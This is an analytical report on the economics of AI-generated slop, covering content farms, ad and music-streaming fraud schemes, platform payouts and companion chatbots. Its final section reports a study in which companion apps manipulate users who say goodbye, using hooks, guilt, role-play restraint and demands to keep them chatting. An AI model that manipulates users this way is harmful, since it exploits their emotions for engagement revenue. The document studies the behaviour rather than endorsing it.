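In the second quarter there were more than five times as many slop sites as a year earlier, but traffic to them had only quadrupled, so the average site had about a fifth fewer visits. This could be the crowding that the selection model predicts when a method spreads faster than its audience, or DoubleVerify may have become better at finding small sites.

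Other counts vary widely. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, listed 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages in March 2026. Jordaan reported in July that Jean-Marc Manach's count for French alone, one of those 16 languages, was about five times as high. DeepSee flagged at least 10,000 new slop sites every month in 2025, according to Digiday.

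Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. NewsGuard counts only news and information sites that hide their use of AI and could pass for human work. Its tracker also requires strong evidence that nobody properly oversees the content, which is not among the three criteria in its March announcement. DeepSee's figure covers slop of any kind. Some content farms do not depend on revenue. NewsGuard (2026) links 358 of the sites it counts, about one in eight, to a pro-Russian influence operation that wants to spread its stories whether or not they earn anything.

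NewsGuard says its list of AI content farms more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 sites in a year, more than the whole list contains, so the pace must be recent. It may partly reflect an automated detector that NewsGuard launched in the same announcement. The detector, built with the firm Pangram Labs, finds candidate sites for NewsGuard's analysts to review.

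DoubleVerify, NewsGuard and DeepSee all sell ways to detect or avoid such sites, and a larger problem brings them more customers. Their totals can also rise because their tools improve. TAG relied on two such firms as well, but it reported slop as a share of a known amount of spending, and found that share to be small. This share is a better guide to how much money is involved than a count of websites, many of which may have almost no readers. However, TAG has only one measurement, so it can't show a trend. The closest thing to a trend is ANA's MFA figure, which rose from about 0.5% in 2025 to 1.1% in early 2026, although the group of advertisers changed between those measurements.

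### One company that changed its method

Website counts rarely show why an operator adds another site. Brown Brothers Media, which bought established news sites and filled them with AI-written articles, is a partial exception because reporters could trace its business from before it used AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company started in the early 2020s with a limited number of brands. According to AV Club's *Read This*, the founders had settled in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and paid gig workers in Southeast Asia to produce articles.

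Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI. They counted many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across its sites. Harrison Dupré found that the company bought more sites as it automated more. AV Club reported that the company had more monthly page views than the US broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as *The Washington Post*.

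This looks like the reinvestment described by the replicator rule. But the company's accounts are private, and it may have bought more sites simply because struggling publications had become cheap. The founder of *VegOut*, who sold it after about ten years, said the new owners had made it "just another AI-written content website".

As automation spread, the sites also published plagiarised work, made-up reporting and first-hand accounts of events that never happened, under the names of experts who did not exist. They ran many slight variations of the same story with long, emotional headlines, and these stories often filled the top of Google News' "For You" page. Each extra version costs the operator almost nothing and adds another chance of being recommended, while the original reporting moves further down the page.

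When the reporters first asked Google about the network, it gave a general comment and took no lasting action that they could see. About two weeks after their investigation appeared, the sites were gone from Google News. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026) reports that even a search for a site's exact name found only its social media accounts, mentions elsewhere or unrelated organisations. An operator with one main source of visitors could therefore lose most of its audience within weeks, even after the chance of detection had seemed close to zero.

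### Paying for false stories without knowing it

Advertising paid for unreliable sites before AI made them cheap to produce. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues found that ads from companies in many industries appeared on misinformation websites between 2019 and 2021, and that automated ad placement made this more common. Most of the decision-makers they surveyed did not know that their own company's ads ran on such sites, and strongly preferred to keep them off. In an experiment with consumers, the researchers also found that companies could lose customers over these ads.

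AI content farms quickly became part of this system. In 2023 NewsGuard found 393 ads from 141 major brands on 55 unreliable AI-generated news sites, as MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* reported. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer, although Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and several other large companies.

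These examples show that false stories can earn money, but not that they earn more than true ones. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports a similar problem on YouTube, where it estimates that 81% of eligible low-credibility channels earn money from the platform, compared with 90% of high-credibility ones.

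## Investigations of ad and streaming fraud

A content farm needs visitors, and the slop sites in TAG's data showed their ads mostly to real people. In ad and streaming fraud, the operator instead uses software to load ads, click on them or play songs, and is paid for this fake activity without having an audience.

A fraudster therefore spends money on devices, accounts and disguise, and the content only has to get past whoever checks it. Platforms and advertisers would refuse to pay for any faked view they recognised, so detection matters more to a fraudster than to a content farm, which may break no rule.

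### Three schemes that HUMAN Security found

HUMAN Security, a firm that sells protection against bots, published detailed accounts of three schemes in 2025 and 2026. Abel, Kaye and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, traced one of them, SlopAds, to a set of Android apps. On some phones, the apps opened hidden web pages and clicked on the ads there. The pages were game and news sites owned by the operators, who collected the ad revenue.

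Trapdoor worked in two steps, according to Abel, Joye and colleagues in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*. People installed an ordinary-looking app, such as a PDF reader, which showed them ads falsely warning that the app was out of date. Anyone who accepted the "update" got a second app that loaded hidden pages and tapped the ads on them. The revenue could pay for more false warnings, which would bring in more phones. The replicator rule assumes this kind of reinvestment, but HUMAN did not trace the money.

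When a person streams a programme on a television, advertisers receive a bid request offering them the chance to show that viewer an ad. Herbig, Joye and colleagues, in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert*, found that NewsJunkie's sellers sent such requests when no one was watching, without needing anyone's phone. In two months, 42.2 billion requests named one local news app for Jacksonville, Florida, or about 700 a day for each of the city's roughly one million residents. The app had 185 reviews, while a similar one for Kansas City had 368 reviews and only 117 million requests. Jacksonville ranked 21st among the cities listed as the requests' origin.

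| Scheme and date of report | What HUMAN counted | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopAds, September 2025 | 224 apps, 38 million downloads, 2.3 billion bid requests a day at peak | Advertisers whose ads loaded on hidden pages | Google removed the apps; the operators kept submitting new ones |
| Trapdoor, May 2026 | 455 apps, 24 million downloads, 659 million bid requests a day at peak | Advertisers whose ads loaded on hidden pages | Google removed the apps HUMAN had identified; new batches kept appearing |
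| NewsJunkie, July 2026 | Up to nearly 2 billion invalid bid requests a day for each seller | Advertisers who thought they were reaching television viewers | HUMAN says it disrupted the scheme; the sellers switched to other apps |

HUMAN's reports mention no arrests or refunds. Two earlier schemes continued after their discovery, according to PPC Land (2026). Camu, which used pirated content sites, shrank from 2.5 billion bid requests a day to about 100 million over nine months. The operators of Konfety, a scheme involving counterfeit apps, turned almost immediately to ad networks that HUMAN did not protect. One firm's defences can therefore push fraud towards other payers, so total fraud may fall by less than the firm measures.

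### How detection changes what survives

The SlopAds and Trapdoor apps committed fraud only if the user had come to them through the operators' own ads. The apps behaved normally for anyone who found them directly in the store, as a researcher probably would.

This restraint reduced the operators' daily revenue but could increase their total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scheme earns $1,000 a day and lasts 30 days before a platform closes it, while a more restrained version earns $400 a day and lasts 120 days. The first earns $30,000 in total and the second $48,000, so an operator who compares the totals will keep the restrained version. Fraud that resembles ordinary use can spread in this way even though it earns less per phone each day.

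Trapdoor used the same kind of selective activation that SlopAds had used a year earlier. Abel and colleagues take this as a sign that fraudsters have found a reliable way to separate targets from researchers. The similarity fits selection by copying, but the same people may have run both schemes, or HUMAN may be better at finding schemes that resemble ones it already knows.

### Michael Smith and the need for more songs

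From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used bots to play music he claimed as his on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, with up to 10,000 accounts active at a time. He explained in emails why he changed his method.

The scheme could make money because a subscriber pays a fixed price, while royalties depend on the number of plays. In October 2017 Smith calculated that 661,440 plays a day would bring in $1,207,128 a year, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). At that rate of half a cent a play, an account that costs $3 a month and plays 600 songs a day would earn $90 a month.

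Smith began with his own catalogue. In March 2018 a distributor that places independent music on streaming services flagged one of his songs for suspected abuse. In October it warned him that several services had complained and that it planned to remove his releases. He denied any fraud. Law360 quotes an email from that year in which he proposed a solution: "we need a TON of content with small amounts of streams".

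Michael Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs from an accomplice, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Spread over 200,000 songs, his 661,440 daily plays would have given each song about three plays a day, compared with about 660 if he had used only 1,000 songs.

Smith's bots could fake an audience for any recording, but he needed AI to produce enough songs affordably to get round checks on individual songs. If musicians had charged $50 a song, 200,000 songs would have cost $10 million, more than the whole scheme earned.

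His total still stood out. In April 2023 his tracks had 80.9 million plays from family-plan accounts on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streams in the US, noticed irregularities and withheld its payments to him, but the streaming services kept paying him until prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

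Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal charge for music streaming fraud that used AI. Smith also agreed to return about $8 million. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

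The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people see little legal risk in faking streams. They may be right, since there has been only one prosecution in the US so far. If the authorities caught one such operator in a hundred, the expected repayment on $8 million would be $80,000, and the only other large deterrent would be the prospect of prison.

Most of the money came from other musicians. A streaming service divides up its revenue each month, so royalties for fake plays reduce what everyone else receives. Smith's lawyers argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful financial harm. If that is true, it helps explain why the scheme lasted, because no single victim lost enough to have a reason to investigate.

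### AI-made music on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer runs an AI detector on the music it receives, so its figures cover the whole platform, not only investigated schemes. It now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). In January 2025 the share was roughly 10% (The Next Web, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026).

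AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening. In 2025, Deezer judged up to 85% of their streams fraudulent, compared with 8% across its catalogue (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). The company does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fake.

Most of the fake plays that Deezer caught probably went to music other than AI tracks. If AI tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fake, they would account for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points of fraud, or a third. With 1% of streams, they would account for about a tenth. This estimate is rough because it combines a listening share from 2026 with fraud rates from 2025.

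Deezer says that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud. But the 85% figure is the fraudulent share of streams of AI tracks, and a few tracks with many bot plays could account for most of the fraudulent streams. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which raises that share by reducing honest listening. It sells its detector to other companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

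### Why tiny success rates can pay

AI-made tracks, like AutoBait's slide shows, cost so little to make that uploaders can afford for most of them to fail. Email spammers relied on the same economics long before generative AI.

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues took control of part of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They changed the links in its spam to lead to a harmless imitation of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days, the computers sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails. About 10,500 people visited the site and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Their orders would have come to $2,731.88.

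That is $7.86 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues put the going rate for sending spam at a little under $80 per million, so anyone who paid it would have lost about nine tenths of their money. Storm's operators used other people's computers and electricity, so another million emails cost them almost nothing. The researchers therefore suspected that the operators were running the pharmacy campaign themselves. The researchers controlled about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that the whole campaign could bring in $3.5 million a year, though 28 orders are a very small sample.

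Filters alone could not make spam unprofitable. If a filter stops nine emails in ten, a spammer who pays nothing per email can send ten times as many, at least until they run out of hijacked computers to send from. It hurt spammers more when banks stopped processing their customers' card payments.

Smith's bots had an advantage over Storm because they did not have to persuade anyone, whereas Storm had to persuade one person in twelve million. But each bot needed a paid account, so Smith's costs never came as close to zero as Storm's.

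### Do AI agents produce the fake traffic?

So far, investigators have found that AI makes the content and helps bots recognise ads, while people still design the fraud. The best-documented case is Fuyao, a botnet of cheap television boxes that pose as phones and click ads on AI-generated websites. Falé's *The Fuyao Enterprise* attributes the botnet to Fengwo Group, a Chinese company that advertises more than 120,000 "AI digital humans" for rent.

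Fuyao's bots use an image-recognition model to find ads on a page, partly because fixed scripts tend to fail when a website's layout changes. Fuyao is a pipeline with some machine vision rather than an agent, because employees assemble each fraud routine in advance by dragging blocks of code together.

The developers had also written code that would let GPT-4o choose where to click and which page to visit next, but nothing in the software used it. Falé thinks they abandoned the idea. They may have done so partly because every request to GPT-4o costs money, while a small model on the box is free to run. The requests would also pass through Microsoft's servers, which could expose the fraud.

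Other evidence is weaker. HUMAN saw the SlopAds operators training an AI tool but did not establish that it generated any traffic. DoubleVerify reported that television ad fraud schemes rose 140% between early 2025 and early 2026. OECD's *AI-Driven CTV Ad Fraud Surges 140% Globally* attributes the rise to AI in a machine-written summary. The figure counts schemes and variants, so it does not measure money or show how many schemes used an agent. Agents that browse the web for their users may also load ads that no person sees, even when nobody intends fraud. None of these investigations counts such views.

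### What the caught schemes leave out

Public researchers missed the Fuyao botnet for several years, until Falé found it by chance. He had registered a web address that the company had let expire, so that he could study security flaws in television boxes. He noticed that many of the boxes contacting the address sent data identifying them as phones.

Conclusions from known cases therefore suffer from a form of survivorship bias in which the surviving schemes, rather than the failed ones, are missing from the record. Suppose 100 careless schemes and 100 careful ones are running, and investigators find 90 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones. Nine tenths of known schemes would then be careless, although only half of all schemes are. Better disguises in newer reports could mean that fraudsters have improved, or that investigators can now find schemes they used to miss.

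The sizes of known schemes are also hard to interpret. HUMAN Security counts bid requests, but many of these receive no bid, and a seller can offer one ad slot through several exchanges. HUMAN's press release on Trapdoor (2026) gives a peak of 480 million requests a day, while its technical report gives 659 million.

HUMAN could not say how much SlopAds cost advertisers, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. At its peak, the scheme made 2.3 billion requests a day. If 1% of them became paid impressions at $1 per thousand, it would have taken $23,000 a day. If 10% did at $3 per thousand, it would have taken $690,000 a day.

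Falé estimates Fuyao's revenue at $47,500 a day by assuming that each device earns $1 a day from ten clicks and 25 cents from ad views, then multiplying by about 38,000 devices. The device count may include some devices more than once under different identities, and it omits newer models.

Global estimates are weaker still. PPC Land cites research from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, that puts fraud losses at 15% to 25% of the world's ad spending. The world spends more than $1 trillion a year on advertising, so losses would be at least $150 billion. Published losses for individual schemes are far smaller, such as $14.5 million for StreamScam, a television ad fraud exposed in 2021, and $2.5 million for ShadowBot in 2025. More than 10,000 schemes the size of StreamScam would be needed to reach $150 billion. Undiscovered fraud may account for some of the difference, but known cases cannot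 show how much.

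## Social platforms that pay for engagement

Michael Smith had to pay for the accounts that played his songs. On a social platform, an operator can reach real people at no charge, because the platform's recommendation system finds the audience. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X have also paid operators for the attention their posts receive.

### How the programmes turn attention into money

YouTube shares ad revenue with members of its Partner Program. Under a rule set in 2018, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the previous twelve months (equivalent to 48,000 five-minute views) before it can apply. *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) cites anecdotal estimates that members earn $3 to $5 per 1,000 views. Creators of Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, have kept 45% of the ad revenue from them since February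 2023, according to eMarketer's *Twitter enters the ad revenue sharing race*.

X pays users for views of their posts by its paying subscribers. Under its Original Content Rewards Program, which replaced an older scheme in September 2026, a view counts if a subscriber sees at least half of the post in the home feed. Applicants need a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed impressions from verified users in 90 days. X does not publish the rate it pays.

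X counts each subscriber once per post, so repeat views add nothing, but the same subscriber can add a view for each new post. An operator can meet the entry requirement with one post a day that gets about 5,600 impressions, or with fifty that get about 110 each. X's rules deny payment for any post "created or posted using automated means", which excludes most agents if X can detect them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that Medium, Pixiv and Reddit go further and refuse to pay for any AI-generated content.

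TikTok pays creators through the Creativity Program, introduced in 2023 for videos longer than one minute, and through TikTok Shop, which pays a commission when a viewer buys a product through a creator's video. Facebook has paid a performance bonus, and people who teach others how to earn it have made their own claims about the rate.

### Learning a format from a tutorial

*Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi tutorial on YouTube in which Gyan Abhishek scrolls through AI-made pictures of starving people and stops at one of an emaciated old man covered in insects. He says Indian viewers are emotional and will like, comment on and share such a picture. He also says Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes, and he promises to show how to make the images with AI.

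He says the picture got 700 likes within a few hours and must have earned $100, though at his own rate it would have earned $70. Even $70 is more than a week's GDP per person in India, which was about $52 in 2024, or $2,700 a year. He also points to a page of AI-made houses shaped like animals, whose viewers were mostly American. Advertisers pay more to reach Americans, so an operator in India can earn American ad rates while paying Indian living costs.

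Koebler reports that creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines learned their methods from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. People who teach a method can earn money even if their students make none, so they may keep teaching it after it stops paying. They also choose which examples to show. Abhishek showed a page with 112,000 followers, which may have succeeded by luck, like the last coin-tossers in Alchian's illustration.

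Software sellers also spread formats. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools* covers tools used to make several familiar kinds of TikTok video, including Reddit stories and "would you rather" quizzes.

### AI-made pictures on Facebook

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. They found these pages by searching for repeated captions, following connections between pages, and checking tips from users and recommendations in their own feeds. They judged whether images were AI-made by looking for errors, such as a figure with three hands, and for long runs of pictures in the same style.

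The median page had 81,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023. Many comments suggested that people thought the images were real photographs, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting.

The captions show how closely operators copied one another. The caption "Made it with my own hands" usually accompanied a picture of a humble person beside a carving or drawing. One page used it on an image of Jesus as a crab, where it made no sense, and the post still received 209,000 reactions.

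Fifty of the 125 pages had changed their names, and the old names often referred to unrelated subjects. A touring band's page had about 9,400 followers when it was renamed "Life Nature" in December 2023, and it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked it. Like Brown Brothers Media, which bought established news sites, the new owner took over an established page, and probably added fake followers to it.

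Most of the spam pages apparently earned their money outside Facebook. They posted a picture and put a link to a website full of ads in the first comment. Scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to collect personal details. DiResta and Goldstein inferred these motives from what the pages posted, without interviewing any owners. Their search also favoured English-language pages and operators who made obvious mistakes, and it cannot show how common such pages are on Facebook.

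### Invented doctors on TikTok Shop

An operator paid by commission needs viewers to buy rather than just watch, because a view that leads to no sale earns nothing. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* (July 2026) describes how creators promoting a supplement brand called Rosabella adapted to this.

One of them, Harry Chang, explained on YouTube how he made a video for a liver supplement. He copied another account's script, changed it to present the supplement as a secret from abroad, and had AI-generated women deliver it. The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and he says it made him $67,420. That would be about $52 per 1,000 views, more than ten times the usual estimate for YouTube ads. But the earnings figure comes from the title of his own tutorial, and he chose which video to discuss.

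Chang advised using AI characters about the same age as the intended buyers, and said older ones looked wise and credible. The brand's founder said it had paid creators more than $400,000 in a month. A related company advertised for an editor who would make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts.

In February 2026 a competitor, Humann, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators in a private chat group and that hundreds of their videos made unfounded health claims, many of them using invented doctors. Ambrosia replies that the complaint contains no facts showing that Ambrosia induced the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

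Health products suit this kind of selling because buyers may never know whether a capsule helped their liver. If an invented persona in a white coat sells more products and few buyers find out that it is invented, sellers will earn more commission by using one.

The method extends beyond one brand. Arab News' *'Tool for grifters'* reports a surge of AI "doctors" on TikTok who promote questionable sexual remedies. The method also predates AI. Mallory DeMille, who studies the supplement industry, told 404 Media that the new sellers reuse stories that already worked for human influencers.

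### How much of the feed is AI slop, and what it earns

The most widely quoted counts come from Kapwing, a video-editing company. For its *AI Slop Report*, with data from October 2025, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and judged 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) to be AI-generated. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, it did the same on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of 500 videos (59%) as AI slop.

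In both studies, people identified the videos by eye, and Kapwing gives no estimate of how often they were wrong. The TikTok count included low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and voice-overs, which the YouTube study does not mention. This difference and the seven months between the counts could explain some of the gap.

Each count also comes from a single account, and feeds respond to what their users watch. The Decoder reports that the first 16 Shorts included no AI videos and that the proportion of AI videos then climbed steadily. DiResta and Goldstein saw more AI images in their own Facebook feeds after clicking on some for their research. A reviewer who pauses to inspect a suspicious video may therefore be shown more of them.

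AI slop made up a much smaller share of popular channels. Kapwing checked about 15,000 channels, the top 100 in each country, and found 278 that contained nothing but AI slop, or just under 2%. Those 278 channels had 63 billion views and an estimated income of $117 million a year, according to The Guardian's report *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*.

Kapwing's income figures add little to the view counts they are based on. Kapwing took the midpoint of the range given by Social Blade, a website that estimates earnings by applying an assumed rate to a channel's views. The most viewed slop channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, has 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year, which works out at $2.05 per 1,000 views. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel, comes out at $2.00, although advertisers probably pay quite different prices in the two countries.

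At 20 cents per 1,000 views, the monkey videos would have earned about $414,000 in total. They would have earned nothing if YouTube had not admitted the channel to its Partner Program, and Social Blade's data don't show whether it did. The estimates also leave out the operator's costs.

Counting AI-made videos will become a worse way to measure slop as ordinary creators adopt the same tools. In a November 2025 poll, 87% of creators said they had increased their use of AI over the previous year (Mercante, 2026, *The creator economy’s stance on AI is shifting — again*).

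### Does payment change what people post?

An operator who is paid for posting pictures of starving children might have posted them anyway. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers need to compare creators who differ only in whether the platform pays them.

Under a 2018 YouTube rule, channels with just under 1,000 subscribers lost their pay, while those just above kept it. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of payment. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues compared 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers. Over the next six months, those that lost their pay uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than the others, a large effect when the average channel uploaded 3.2. Their share of likes among viewers' likes and dislikes was also 4.8 percentage points lower, although the evidence for that is weaker (p < 0.1). In this group,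 payment seems to have increased output without making the videos worse.

The money may not have been the cause. YouTube said that 99% of the channels it removed from its partner programme had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Their owners also lost partner status, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues argue that the financial loss alone cannot explain the pattern of reactions. About 46% of the channels in their original data had disappeared by the time they collected the rest of the data, though a statistical correction for this left the main results unchanged. Because so few channels were near the threshold, the true effect on uploads could also be much smaller than the estimated 2.8.

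Larger groups of creators have shown smaller effects. *Content demonetisation and creators' participation* (Rasskazova, 2026) found that affected creators uploaded 10% fewer videos per week after YouTube extended its demonetisation rules in 2017. Advertisers were boycotting YouTube at the time, which may also have discouraged these creators.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 5,066 top American channels after a privacy settlement stopped YouTube from personalising ads on children's videos in 2020. Creators of children's videos produced 18% less content. But the settlement also ended personalised recommendations for these videos, so the fall could be due to lost viewers as well as lost income.

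Payment can make one trait more common without affecting another. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after TikTok began paying for videos longer than a minute. The number of these longer videos rose from 39 to 103, far more than chance would produce, while the share of videos about conspiracy theories stayed the same. The study had no comparison group, so long videos may have been becoming more popular anyway.

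More advertising can discourage copying. YouTube used to allow several ad breaks only in videos of at least ten minutes, and in November 2015 it launched a new tool for adding them. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used this change to study more than 15,000 German YouTubers. Those who could show more ads cut their share of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points. Kerkhof suggests that viewers dislike ads and will switch to a similar channel with fewer of them, so creators move to subjects with less competition. An operator whose videos cost almost nothing to make may be able to copy popular formats and fill niches as well.

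The causal evidence is thin. These studies mostly concern human creators before generative AI was widely available, and they measure how much people posted and what they posted about. None measures false identity, reply flooding or AI slop. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some X users to be paid for engagement and others not to be.

### Separating payment from ranking and taste

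In the profit expression, a payout programme sets the payment rate, while ranking and audience taste largely determine the value of the metric it pays for. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) likewise models exposure and money as two separate ways a platform can reward creators. Exposure alone can be enough of a reward if the operator has something to sell or a website with ads.

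| Behaviour | Paid metric that rewards it | What else favours it |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Views, which add up across posts while a failed post costs almost nothing | More posts give the ranking system more chances to pick one |
| Format cloning | Views or sales, which are easier to predict for a proven format | Audiences who already like the format |
| Pity or outrage bait | Likes, comments or views | Ranking by expected engagement |
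| False identity | Commissions, or views in countries where ads cost more | Viewers' trust in doctors and in people like themselves |
| Reply flooding | Engagement with replies, until X stopped paying for it in January 2026 | The audience that a popular post has already gathered |

Abhishek recommended pity bait for earning Facebook's bonus, while many of the pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample used it to send people to websites with ads, so the bonus cannot be the only reason operators made these pictures. Viewers' reactions and Facebook's ranking made the pictures effective, and both the bonus and the ad income gave operators a reason to produce them in bulk.

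Facebook's ranking had also begun to give more reach to accounts that users had no connection with. Posts from these accounts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Some spam pages switched over time from posting links to posting pictures, possibly because their owners believed that Facebook would recommend pictures more often.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) had volunteers install a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. About 6.6% of what users would have seen was toxic, and hiding it made them consume less content. Nobody's pay changed, so the experiment provides direct evidence of how audiences respond to toxic content. A platform that pays by the view will therefore tend to reward toxicity even if toxicity isn't part of its payment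 rule.

Differences in audience may also explain some of the variation in AI slop across TikTok's categories. When Kapwing checked 10,742 videos under popular tags, it classed 57.4% of those in the children's category as AI slop, compared with 33.8% in health and 1.3% in fashion. TikTok pays for videos in all three categories, although commissions and ad prices vary by subject. Small children are poor judges of whether a counting lesson is correct, and people who follow fashion may want to see real clothes on a real person.

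False identities are harder to attribute to payouts. In November 2025 X began showing where accounts were based, which revealed that "Ivanka News" was in Nigeria and "Native American Soul" was in Bangladesh. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* attributes such accounts almost entirely to payout programmes. That is plausible on platforms that share ad revenue, because ads shown to Americans sell for more. But an account's location does not show whether X paid its owner, or whether the owner would have stopped without the money.

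Reply flooding has the clearest connection to payment. X used to pay for engagement with replies, so an operator could earn money by answering popular posts without building a following of its own. According to PPC Land (2026), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that about half of reply spam came from people who used Telegram groups to game the payout programme. He did not explain how X had arrived at that figure. If it is right, the other half was posted for other reasons, such as advertising a product or finding people to defraud, and would remain profitable after X stopped paying for replies.

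## Companion and assistant apps that earn from continued use

An agent in a chatbot app talks directly to the person whose time or subscription earns the operator money, whereas an agent's output on a social platform competes for the attention of strangers. The chatbot can therefore respond when that person tries to leave.

Companion chatbots are built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task (Rijo, *Explaining companion chatbot*, 2026). People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), a third of 15- to 22-year-olds in Germany use or have used AI as an emotional companion. The group argues that providers make more money when users form closer emotional bonds with their products.

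The developer and operator of these apps are often the same company. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, and the Shanghai company MiniMax both trains models and runs Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Chai, by contrast, ran its app in 2023 on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Character.ai began by training its own models and said in 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models. Users create many of the characters on such apps, so the person who writes a character's instructions may neither develop the model nor collect the revenue.

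### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and checked whether the reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. They did this 200 times per app.

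| App | Showed ads | Sold premium extras | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. Their abstract describes the messages as "real farewells", but the researchers supplied them.

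Flourish is a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts to leave, so its true rate was probably below 2%. This shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. Flourish was also the only app in the group without ads or premium extras, which fits the idea that revenue encourages manipulation. But it is only one app, and Chai's rate was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's even though Chai had both sources of revenue.

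De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies deliberately produced such replies, through prompts or training, or never intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from the popular characters shown on the screen. If possessive characters keep people talking and the app promotes characters that people talk to, such characters will spread even if no employee chooses them. Some users may also enjoy the drama.

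### What the tactics gain and what they cost

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on users by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4. The participants then said goodbye, received a randomly assigned reply, and could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an exchange on a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale.

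| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the app audit | Further time in chat | Further messages | Intention to leave the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
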